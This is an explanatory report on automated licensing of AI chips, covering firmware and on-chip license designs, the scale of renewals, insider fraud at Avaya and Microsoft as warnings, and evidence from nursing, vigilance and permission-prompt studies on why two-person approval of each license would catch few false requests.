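# Human approval points in automated licensing of AI chips

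## What a chip license is and how it is issued

Chip licensing is a proposed way to control who can use advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. A chip would work only while it had a valid license, which is a short, digitally signed message that lets one identified chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time. When the license ran out, the chip would stop until its owner got another. A regulator could therefore disable a stolen chip without finding it, by refusing to renew its license.

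Researchers usually call the idea offline licensing because a chip can check a license without an internet connection. Much of the interest in it is a response to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by the research center CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025.

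Nobody is known to license AI chips at the scale of a million chips, where software would have to issue the licenses. Organizations that guard valuable secrets often require dual control, which means two authorized people must each act before an operation goes through. Two people cannot study every license for a million chips, so a regulator would have to choose which decisions they review and find other ways to detect an employee who misuses the software. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from other automated issuers, such as the companies that issue security certificates for websites, and it only partly applies to chips.

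A chip license is data that the chip itself checks repeatedly while in use. It differs from an export license, which is a government's permission to send goods to a particular buyer or country. Officials grant an export license before the chip ships, and the chip never reads it. Under US rules issued in November 2026, for example, companies need an export license to send advanced semiconductors to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

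### What the chip checks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for chips already on the market. The design needs only an update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Each license is a small file containing the chip's device ID, a license ID, an allowance measured in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work) and the regulator's signature. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. The paper's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which last one week on a chip running at 1.65 billion cycles per second.

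The signature makes the file hard to forge. The regulator computes it from the rest of the license using a secret number called a signing key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If an owner changed a single digit of the allowance, the signature would no longer match. The owner could not swap in a different public key either, because the manufacturer signs the firmware and the chip rejects an altered copy at startup.

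When the chip starts up, or has used up its last allowance, it looks in its memory for a license and makes four checks:

- The device ID must be its own, so that one license cannot unlock a thousand chips.
- The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before, so that an owner cannot feed it the same license twice.
- The allowance must be plausible (a negative number, for example, fails).
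- The signature must match the regulator's public key.

If no license passes, the chip computes nothing and reports that it has no license. If one passes, the chip permanently records the license ID, adds the allowance to an internal meter and works normally. The meter falls with each clock cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for the next license. Petrie would like the chip to store several licenses so that the owner's work is not interrupted.

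This design may limit how short a license can be. To record used license IDs securely, Petrie suggests spare eFuses, tiny one-way switches that cannot be reset, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them free. Weekly licenses over five years come to about 260. If each license uses one fuse, a chip with only a few dozen would run out within the first year, so Petrie proposes making each license larger so that the chip needs fewer. But the regulator cannot revoke a license that a chip has accepted, so larger licenses also delay a cutoff. Owners could delay it further by saving up licenses, which do not expire in this design. To counter hoarding, Petrie proposes attestation, a signed report by a chip or server about its identity and the software it runs. The regulator would ask for proof that a chip had used its earlier licenses before granting more.

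Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust version would take about six months to develop, and read NVIDIA's public documentation as implying that the H100 chip already had the most important security features. The acknowledged weakness is physical attack, because one piece of firmware on one chip does the checking. Someone with the right equipment and enough time might tamper with the meter or the halt mechanism.

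### Many locks on one chip

The later design, proposed by Petrie (2025) in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would address that weakness by building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each future chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as addition or data routing, and disables it unless the block has recently received a valid license. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a percent of a chip the size of the H100.

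Each block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use, who replies with a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the license's signature against a public key hardwired into the circuit, adds the stated amount to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it performs. It stops when the allowance reaches zero. Because an old license won't work with a new nonce, the block needs no permanent record of used licenses, which avoids the earlier design's fuse shortage. But every restart requires new licenses, so a data center recovering from a power cut would send a burst of requests.

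In the 2024 design, the license names the chip. The 2025 design relies on random nonces, which do not identify the chip that generated them. The issuer therefore needs separate evidence, such as an attestation, that a batch of nonces came from a registered chip and not from a smuggled one whose owner is using a registered chip's identity.

Making chips harder to tamper with also shifts attacks toward the issuing of licenses, because a person who can get a genuine signature on a license has no reason to physically attack the chip. Petrie acknowledges this for stolen keys, which would let a thief generate unlimited valid licenses and bypass the whole mechanism.

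### One renewal from request to delivery

Suppose a cloud company in Ohio owns a chip of the 2024 type whose allowance will run out on Thursday. The chip has used licenses before, and nothing about its owner or status has changed. It needs a renewal, which is a further license for a chip that already holds or has used one. Petrie describes how the request arrives and how the license gets back. Neither of the two designs specifies the steps in between for chips, so the steps described here follow the ordinary pattern of automated issuers such as web certificate authorities.

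On Tuesday the company's software sends a license request with the device ID to the issuing service. This service is software that checks requests against the rules and has the approved ones signed. The request may also include an attestation. For chips with no network connection, the owner could collect the device IDs and send them by email or through a web form.

The issuing service looks up the device ID in the chip registry, a database of chips, their owners, locations and eligibility. The entry lists the Ohio company as the owner and a permitted site as the location, with no report of theft. The service then applies the issuance policy, the machine-readable rules that determine which requests are approved, how long each license lasts and what limits it carries. A simple policy might grant a seven-day license to any chip whose owner is in good standing and that has had no other license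 in the past five days, and the Ohio chip meets both conditions.

Next the service fills in the license fields and passes them to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds the signing key and signs without revealing it, which makes the key very hard to copy. The HSM returns a signature in a fraction of a second, without checking whether the registry entry behind the request is true. The service also adds the license to an issuance log, a record of every license signed, kept in a form that exposes later changes. Auditors can use the log for reconciliation, which means comparing two independently kept records, such as licenses signed and chips registered, and explaining every difference.

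Petrie proposes that the regulator decide on and sign each license, and that the chip manufacturer distribute the finished licenses from servers it already runs. Petrie thinks the manufacturer probably should not make the decisions, because refusing a license could bring it bad publicity, which creates a conflict of interest. Once the license reaches Ohio, the company's software loads it into the chip's memory. When the meter reaches zero on Thursday, the chip makes its four checks and keeps running.

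No person looked at this request, but people had shaped the outcome earlier. Somebody entered the chip in the registry under that owner and address, somebody wrote the five-day rule, and somebody set up the service so that the HSM would accept its instructions. The renewal would have gone through in the same way even if any of those acts had been dishonest.

### From one renewal to a million

If one million registered chips each needed a new seven-day license every week, the issuing service would have to sign about 143,000 renewals a day, which is 5,950 an hour or 1.7 a second around the clock. That is far more than pairs of human approvers could examine at a reasonable cost. The fleet size is hypothetical but plausible, since the estimate for smuggled chips alone is nearly half a million.

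The design with many security blocks needs far more signatures. In a footnote, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day, which makes two billion signatures daily. (The footnote puts the total over five years at about 36 trillion. Its own factors multiply to 3.65 trillion, a slip that makes no difference to the point at issue, which is that a 128-bit nonce will practically never repeat.)

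| | Example fleet | Petrie's 2025 assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million | 1 million |
| Signatures per chip per week | 1 | 14,000 |
| Signatures per day | about 143,000 | 2 billion |
| Signatures per second, on average | 1.7 | about 23,000 |
| Decisions about chips per day | about 143,000 | 2 million, if one decision covers all of a chip's blocks |

The last row matters most for human approval. All of a chip's blocks share the same eligibility, so a service could decide once per chip and then have a thousand nonces signed. That would still require two million decisions a day, fourteen times the load of the example fleet. The service could handle the remaining signatures by buying enough signing hardware or licensing less often. Petrie advises making licenses last for days to survive network failures, which is somewhat at odds with the assumption of two per day.

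### Who decides

Research on chip licensing has concentrated on the chip more than on how licenses are issued. Petrie (2025) names domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement as possible authorizers, but treats how they would make authorization decisions as out of scope. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list "How should licenses be issued?" among the open questions in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report based on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. They call it primarily a policy question and suggest that engineers could help by designing systems in which several parties provide licenses together. They also list the question of how much work each license should allow, because smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals.

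Both of Petrie's papers propose a form of shared control. The 2024 paper suggests that each license might need signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The 2025 paper recommends requiring independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock every chip. These are sensible protections against a stolen key. At 143,000 licenses a day, however, each regulator would have to use software to sign, and if they all relied on the same registry, a false entry there would result in a license with every required signature.

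Dual control could instead apply to decisions that are rare enough for a person to think about and that each govern thousands of renewals nobody will see. Two people could approve changes to the issuance policy or to the chip registry. They could give a batch approval, a single decision that lets the service sign no more than a stated number of licenses within a stated period. They could also set the rate cap, a technical limit on how many licenses the service issues per unit of time, whether overall, to one customer or to one chip.

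### What exists in December 2026

Licensing of chip features is an established commercial practice. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. Those licenses control extra functions, while a chip license in Petrie's sense controls whether the chip computes at all, so it has to withstand owners with stronger reasons to break it.

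The closest thing to a licensing system now operating for AI chips is a monitoring tool. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it would require neocloud providers (companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. NVIDIA said it covers over 100,000 data center processors, a tenth of the example fleet.

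Fleet Intelligence does include attestation, which would be useful to a service that issues licenses. As NVIDIA describes it, the processor signs measurements of its own state, and a remote service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This is available commercially, but only for the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A failed check does not switch anything off. The software on the customer's machines is read-only, and NVIDIA said when it first presented the service in December 2025 that its processors have no kill switches.

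Congress has also focused on location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, facility inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not signed reports from the chip) or signals that reveal a chip's location could each meet the requirement. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. As described in these sources, the bill does not require a chip to get permission to run. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think tank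 analysis, found that the draft bill prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and postpones performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

The act is one of three chip bills that lawmakers have considered attaching to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, with the text of the defense package expected within days. So as of early December, the location requirement looked likely to become law but had not yet done so.

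A requirement for operating licenses is further off. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require advanced chips to have a license to operate, and the license would have to be verified before a chip could connect. Reuters described an earlier plan of his that would have had regulators write rules to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. An export license is a legal permission, so to enforce such a rule on the chip, a regulator would have to convert the license into a signed message the chip can read.

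## How an insider can misuse an automated license issuer

An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access, can keep a smuggled chip running without stealing the signing key. The issuing service will have a license signed for any request that looks acceptable, and several ordinary jobs let a person make a bad request look acceptable. Research on chip licensing has paid little attention to these people. Petrie's 2025 list of threats to the systems outside the chip covered deletion of the keys, theft of the keys and loss of the network connection, but not misuse of the issuing service by its own staff. The 2024 paper does mention that an attacker might persuade an insider at the chip manufacturer to put a back door in the firmware.

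### What different employees could do

The jobs described here are typical of automated issuers in general.

A customer support employee who can file requests on customers' behalf could file false ones. Petrie noted in 2024 that smugglers would need false license applications to keep their chips working. Suppose someone has smuggled 500 of the Ohio company's chips abroad and nobody has reported them missing. The employee requests renewals in the company's name and emails the licenses to the smuggler. The chips keep running, and the records list the company as the requester. This works only for chips that the registry lists as eligible. If the policy requires an attestation, the smuggler also has to supply a convincing one.

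A clerk who maintains the chip registry could remove the first of those obstacles by entering smuggled chips as the property of a respectable-looking company, or by deleting a theft report. After one false entry for a chip, the service would issue it a genuine license every week with no further help from the clerk.

An engineer who writes or installs the issuance policy could affect every chip at once. If the engineer changed the five-day wait between licenses in the Ohio example to five hours, an owner could collect about 33 one-week licenses in a week. Unused licenses do not expire in Petrie's 2024 design, so the owner's chip could run for more than seven months after the regulator tried to cut it off. The engineer could also easily pass the change off as a typing error.

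Operations staff may need to be able to raise the rate cap to handle bursts of requests, such as those after a power cut. Raising the cap issues no licenses itself, but it increases the damage that another kind of misuse can do. Under a cap of 150,000 licenses a day, a dishonest employee could add about 7,000 false ones to the example fleet's usual 143,000. Without a cap, the employee could add as many as the signing hardware could produce.

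Database and system administrators could alter records, for instance to make it look as if a colleague had filed a request. This doesn't unlock a chip either, but it lets other misuse go on for longer and may send investigators after the wrong person. The issuance log's protections cover only its own entries, so an administrator might still be able to edit the separate account records that identify who made each request.

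Several of these employees could also withhold licenses from a lawful owner. The registry clerk could mark the owner's chips as stolen, or operations staff could block the owner's account. In the example fleet, the chips would stop within about a week unless the owner had licenses in reserve. A competitor or a hostile government might pay an employee to do this, and an extortionist could demand money from the owner. One goal of Petrie's 2025 design is to prevent anyone from exploiting the security blocks to stop legitimate use. But a chip that stops because the issuer refused a license is working as designed, so the issuer's own procedures have to protect against wrongful refusal.

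One person may hold several of these powers. A system administrator, for example, might be able to take over accounts, generate licenses and edit the records afterward. An employee of Avaya, a maker of business telephone systems, did all three.

### Avaya's telephone licenses

Avaya sold a telephone system called IP Office to small and midsize companies. To turn on features such as voicemail, customers had to buy Avaya-generated license keys from an authorized distributor or reseller. Brad Pearce, a longtime Avaya customer service employee, used his system administrator privileges to generate tens of thousands of keys that he then sold, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Sentenced for Massive $88M Business Telephone System Software License Piracy* (2024). Each license cost from under $100 to thousands of dollars, and the stolen ones had a total retail value of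 more than $88 million.

Pearce also took over the accounts of former Avaya employees and generated more keys through them. He altered information about the accounts to hide what he was doing, and Avaya did not discover the fraud for many years. The department's announcements do not explain what exposed it.

Avaya had tied its licenses to hardware by requiring customers to associate each license with a memory card that had a unique serial number, and to keep the card as long as they used the license. The serial number served much the same purpose as the device ID in a chip license. It did not stop an employee who could generate as many genuine licenses as his buyers wanted.

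His main buyer was Jason Hines, who ran a telephone business in New Jersey that Avaya no longer authorized as a reseller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Business Owner Pleads Guilty in Massive International Scheme* (2023) describes Hines as one of the world's biggest users of the license system. He bought more than 55% of the stolen licenses, some under the alias Joe Brown. Comparing the system's largest users with Avaya's list of authorized resellers might have exposed him, although the alias and the altered records would have made that harder.

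Pearce and Hines sold the fraudulent licenses for far less than the wholesale price, and Pearce told Hines that nobody else could supply same-day licenses at anything close to his price, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer System Administrator and Spouse Plead Guilty in Massive Scheme* (2023).

Pearce's wife, Dusti, did the accounting. *Insiders Sell $88m of Pirated Avaya Licenses* (Stephen, 2022) reported in early July 2022 that a grand jury had indicted all three. Hines pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in July 2023, and the Pearces pleaded guilty to the same charge that September. The licensing system is no longer in use.

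| | Sentence | Date | Forfeiture | Agreed restitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pearce | 4 years in prison | July 2024 | $4 million | $17 million |
| Dusti Pearce | 1 year and 1 day in prison | June 2024 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Jason Hines | 18 months in prison, then 18 months of home confinement | July 2024 | $2 million | more than $5 million |

### Microsoft's gift cards

Volodymyr Kvashuk, who worked on Microsoft's online store, stole from the company with only a software tester's access. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Volodymyr Kvashuk* (2022), the federal appeals court decision upholding his conviction, gives the fullest account of his fraud. Testers made purchases in the live store, using test accounts and special card numbers that the store accepted without charging a bank. The store blocked shipments of physical goods to testers but did not block digital gift cards,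 so a tester who ordered one received an email with a real 25-character code that anyone could redeem for store credit. Microsoft had believed that testers could not obtain anything of value, according to a district court order in *United States v. Kvashuk*.

In October 2017, Kvashuk used his own test account to order a single code, which went toward a Microsoft Office subscription. Two weeks later he ordered about $10,000 worth. He then obtained $10 million in codes through the test accounts of three colleagues, whose login details he had taken. He had written a program to order codes in bulk, according to Windows Central's *Here's how a Microsoft employee stole $10 million in Xbox gift cards*. Buyers on an online marketplace paid him 55 to 60 cents in Bitcoin for each dollar of credit.

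In February 2018 Microsoft's fraud team noticed a sudden rise in Xbox subscriptions bought with store credit. Game Developer describes the sign as a jump in gift card transactions with no matching rise in revenue. The team traced the credit to two of the test accounts and suspended them on March 15. The team suspected an outsider, because the orders had come from internet addresses outside Microsoft. The investigator who interviewed the two account holders also did not think they were involved. A week later the team saw another spike, from the third colleague's account, and suspended that account the next day. Microsoft canceled $1.8 million worth of codes before anyone redeemed them, but still lost about $8.2 million.

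To find the thief, the investigators looked for other accounts that had used the same internet addresses. Kvashuk's accounts were among the matches, but the addresses belonged to a virtual private network, a service that hides a user's own address, and many Microsoft employees used it. A nearly unique device identifier provided stronger evidence by connecting his own test account to the first two stolen ones. Microsoft fired him in June 2018, and a jury convicted him of 18 felonies in February 2020. That November a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to pay $8,344,586 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Microsoft software engineer sentenced to nine years in prison*.

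### Lessons for chip licensing, and their limits

The keys and codes that Pearce and Kvashuk stole were produced by their companies' own systems, so testing whether one was authentic would not have exposed the fraud. Both men also worked through other people's accounts, so account activity logs would have pointed to the wrong person. They sold in large quantities at a discount. According to Windows Central, prosecutors blamed Kvashuk alone for worldwide swings in the resale price of Xbox gift cards.

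Microsoft noticed Kvashuk's theft about four months after he ordered his first code, while Pearce went undetected for years. One likely reason is that Pearce could alter the records that might have exposed him. Nothing in the appeals court's account suggests that Kvashuk could change the sales data that Microsoft's fraud team was watching. He also stole a large amount very quickly, which made him easier to notice. Microsoft still recovered less than a fifth of the value, because it could not take back codes that people had already redeemed. A regulator would have a similar problem with any license that a chip had already accepted.

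Two prosecuted frauds are thin evidence about a service that nobody has built. They can't show how common this kind of misuse is, because a more careful insider might have stolen less and never been caught. They also can't show whether dual control works, because the published accounts don't describe any rule at either company that required a second person's approval. Both men were after money, and neither cut off a lawful customer, so the cases offer no evidence about sabotage.

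Someone supplying chip licenses might also behave differently from either of them. A foreign government could pay an insider well for a modest number of licenses, which would never appear on a public marketplace. Running 10,000 smuggled chips for a year would take 520,000 weekly licenses, but that would add only 1% to what the example fleet uses, which could easily pass for normal growth. But smuggled chips would need new licenses every week, whereas Kvashuk was finished with a code once he had sold it. Each new batch of licenses would give investigators another chance to notice, and if they found the false entries, the chips would soon stop working.

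### The power of a central issuer

Some critics object to having a central issuer at all, however honest its staff. An organization that can renew the licenses of a million chips can also stop those chips, and so can anyone who takes control of it. NVIDIA's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users distrust it.

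NVIDIA had a commercial reason to take this position. It issued the statement soon after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. Part of the argument concerns controls that work without the owner's knowledge, whereas chip owners would request and load the licenses themselves. But the point about single points of failure applies to a licensing service as much as to a hidden switch.

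Supporters of hardware controls concede much of this. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government body with power over AI chips could use it to control the public, and that attackers might target the body to disrupt legitimate work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, concludes that the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept one authority having that leverage over them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 observation by the researcher Lennart Heim that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. The political objection applies most directly to plans such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which a central authority would oversee a system that approves or denies renewals based on current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules.

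The usual safeguard against this misuse is to divide the power. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose security devices whose full designs anyone could inspect. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could control a device's rules. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the devices accept new rules only if all the parties to an agreement, or a large fraction of them, have signed them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that no single government or company be able to revoke licenses, and that the rules lapse unless the parties renew them. O'Gara and colleagues would add legal protections, including court review and whistleblower safeguards, and limit the controls to the highest-risk hardware.

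Dividing the power to sign makes wrongful licenses harder to issue, but it can make lawful ones easier to block. If *n* regulators share the power and *k* of them must sign each license, then *k* dishonest regulators can license a smuggled chip, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block the license of a lawful one. With nine regulators and the two-thirds threshold that Petrie suggested in 2024, it would take six to issue a wrongful license and four to block a lawful one. If all nine had to sign, any one of them could shut down every chip by not signing. The system could require broad agreement before a cutoff only if it kept renewing licenses automatically until enough regulators voted to stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that such arrangements exist only as concepts, without detailed designs.

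Even if several governments agreed on the rules and which chips are eligible, an employee with access like Pearce's could misuse the issuing service without changing either.

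## Why two people cannot check every renewal

The most direct defense against an employee like Pearce would be to have two people approve every license before the HSM signs it. The example fleet of one million chips needs about 143,000 renewals a day. If two people each spend 30 seconds on a renewal, a day's renewals take about 2,380 hours of work, which would require roughly 300 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Chips need licenses on weekends too, so the regulator would have to employ more than 400 people to have 300 working every day. Each would check 960 renewals per shift.

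Longer licenses reduce the labor in proportion:

| License length | Renewals per day | Person-hours per day | People on shift per day | Average time a chip keeps running after a theft report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 2,083 | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 142,857 | 2,381 | 298 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 33,333 | 556 | 69 | 15 days |
| 90 days | 11,111 | 185 | 23 | 45 days |

A stolen chip runs until its current license expires, so longer licenses give a thief more computing time, as the last column shows. If theft reports arrive at random times, half of the license period is left on average. A thief with 10,000 chips would get the equivalent of one chip running for 35,000 days under weekly licenses, and for 450,000 days under 90-day licenses. Both figures assume that the thief has no licenses saved up.

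If each employee cost $100,000 a year, 400 would cost $40 million, or $40 per chip. That is a lot to pay for checking routine renewals, but a determined government could afford it. The stronger objection is that the checking probably wouldn't work. Nobody has studied people approving chip licenses, so the evidence comes from hospitals, simulated control rooms, visual search experiments and software development.

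### Two people on one task

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 looked at whether double-checking affected harm to patients.

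At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses in 2016. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. It also required the check to be independent, meaning that neither nurse could tell the other what to expect. The nurses double-checked more than 93% of the time, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In the rest, one nurse gave the other a detail to be confirmed, such as the name of the drug. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. (The count is so high because it includes departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses.)

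The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. If second approvers took that long on each license, the example fleet would need about 1,900 of them on shift every day, in addition to the first approvers. A license check should be quicker because it doesn't involve inspecting syringes or calculating doses, but 30 seconds is only enough to glance at a few fields on a screen.

The records would not show whether anyone had checked carefully. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, cautions that a documented double check was not necessarily independent or attentive. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step containing the error and not noticed it.

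Nurses double-checking a dose can look at the medicine itself, but a license approver would have only the request and the registry entry. If a dishonest clerk had registered smuggled chips to a respectable company, the request would match the entry, and both approvers could check it without error and still approve the license.

The results outside hospitals are no better. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine studies covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

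One reason is that people put in less effort when someone else is responsible for the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured this in a simulated chemical plant. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, spent 48 minutes on several tasks at once, including checking an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Each person had 144 opportunities to check. Those who believed they were working alone made 112 full checks on average, while those who believed a partner was making the same checks made 85 and checked less as the session went on.

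Two partners together covered 125 of the 144 decisions, not significantly more than one person alone. If both had kept up the solo rate and skipped decisions at random, they would have covered about 137. The researchers had told the pairs that only their joint result would count, an instruction that mattered a great deal in a later experiment. The system made no mistakes during the session, so this experiment measured effort, not the number of errors caught.

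License approvers would have another reason to relax, because every request they saw would already have passed the issuing service's checks. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) tested a similar arrangement with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, some alone and some after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot was right about 95% of the time but missed five defects near the end. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone.

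Both groups had uncovered almost all of every board and taken their time. The researchers suspect that the people working with the robot looked without paying full attention. If so, a regulator couldn't detect the problem by timing its approvers or tracking which fields they opened. An issuing service would probably be right far more often than the robot was, which would give approvers even less reason to doubt it.

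### Looking for something that is almost never there

In the example fleet, one in 2,000 renewals would be a false renewal for one of the Ohio company's 500 smuggled chips. An approver handling 960 renewals a shift would see one of these about every two days.

People get worse at finding things as those things become rarer. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) favor the explanation that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. Experience doesn't seem to help much, since radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern to novices.

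Much rarer targets are even harder to find. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches and found that people were highly prone to miss extremely rare items. One example they give is a possible sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. The 500 smuggled chips would account for 0.05% of renewals.

Some research is more encouraging. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which the effect shrank or vanished when nobody told people whether each answer was correct. License approvers would seldom find out whether an approval had been a mistake, so they might be less affected. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste. People get used to answering that nothing is there, and they often correct themselves if they have the chance. A licensing service could offer that chance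 only by holding each license for a while before delivering it, because nobody can take back a license once the chip has accepted it.

Planting test cases can also help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. The students found more of the Ts in these ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterward. Many airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. But in a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was largely limited to the kind that students had seen more often in the extra displays. A regulator could add fake requests to the queue, but these would mostly train approvers to spot tricks the regulator had already thought of.

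Checking licenses would probably be harder than the tasks in any of these experiments, because a false renewal may contain nothing unusual, whereas a gun in a suitcase is visible to anyone who looks in the right place.

### Approval fatigue

Software developers do something closer to license approval when they use Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

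Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

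An approver who spent 30 seconds on each license would finish the fiftieth request in 25 minutes. If two approvers each caught 5% of false requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would catch just under 10%. Even if each caught 13.6%, the testers' overall rate, the pair would catch only about a quarter.

Anthropic had a reason to want this result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving commands without checking them carefully. Licensing staff would be trained, and checking requests would be their whole job instead of an interruption to it. Most importantly, though, their task would be harder, because the dangerous commands were in plain view, while an insider would take care to make a false request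 look ordinary.

People who tire of approving things also look for ways to avoid it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off. Licensing staff might not be able to switch off the requests, but someone with 960 renewals to check could approve a whole page with one click or give a colleague their password.

Besides catching mistakes, a two-person rule can stop a dishonest approver from acting alone, but none of these studies tested that use. If the service assigned each renewal to a random pair from 300 approvers, two particular accomplices would be paired on about one renewal in 45,000. Random pairing would protect well against corrupt approvers, but it would do little against a customer support employee who files false requests, because that employee needs no accomplice if honest approvers pass almost everything they see.

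### When a second person helps

Some studies support double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an early comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double check and 2.98 with a single check. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of nurses in a simulation caught more errors when they double-checked, but still missed many.

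The most informative result comes from simulations published in March 2026, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with errors planted among them. Nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 78%. All the gain came from nurses with at least five years of experience, whose detection rate rose from 63% to 83%. Less experienced nurses caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, which is consistent with social loafing.

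These nurses had about one planted error to find for every two doses. License approvers might face one false request in 2,000, and years of approving honest renewals would give them little practice at spotting false ones.

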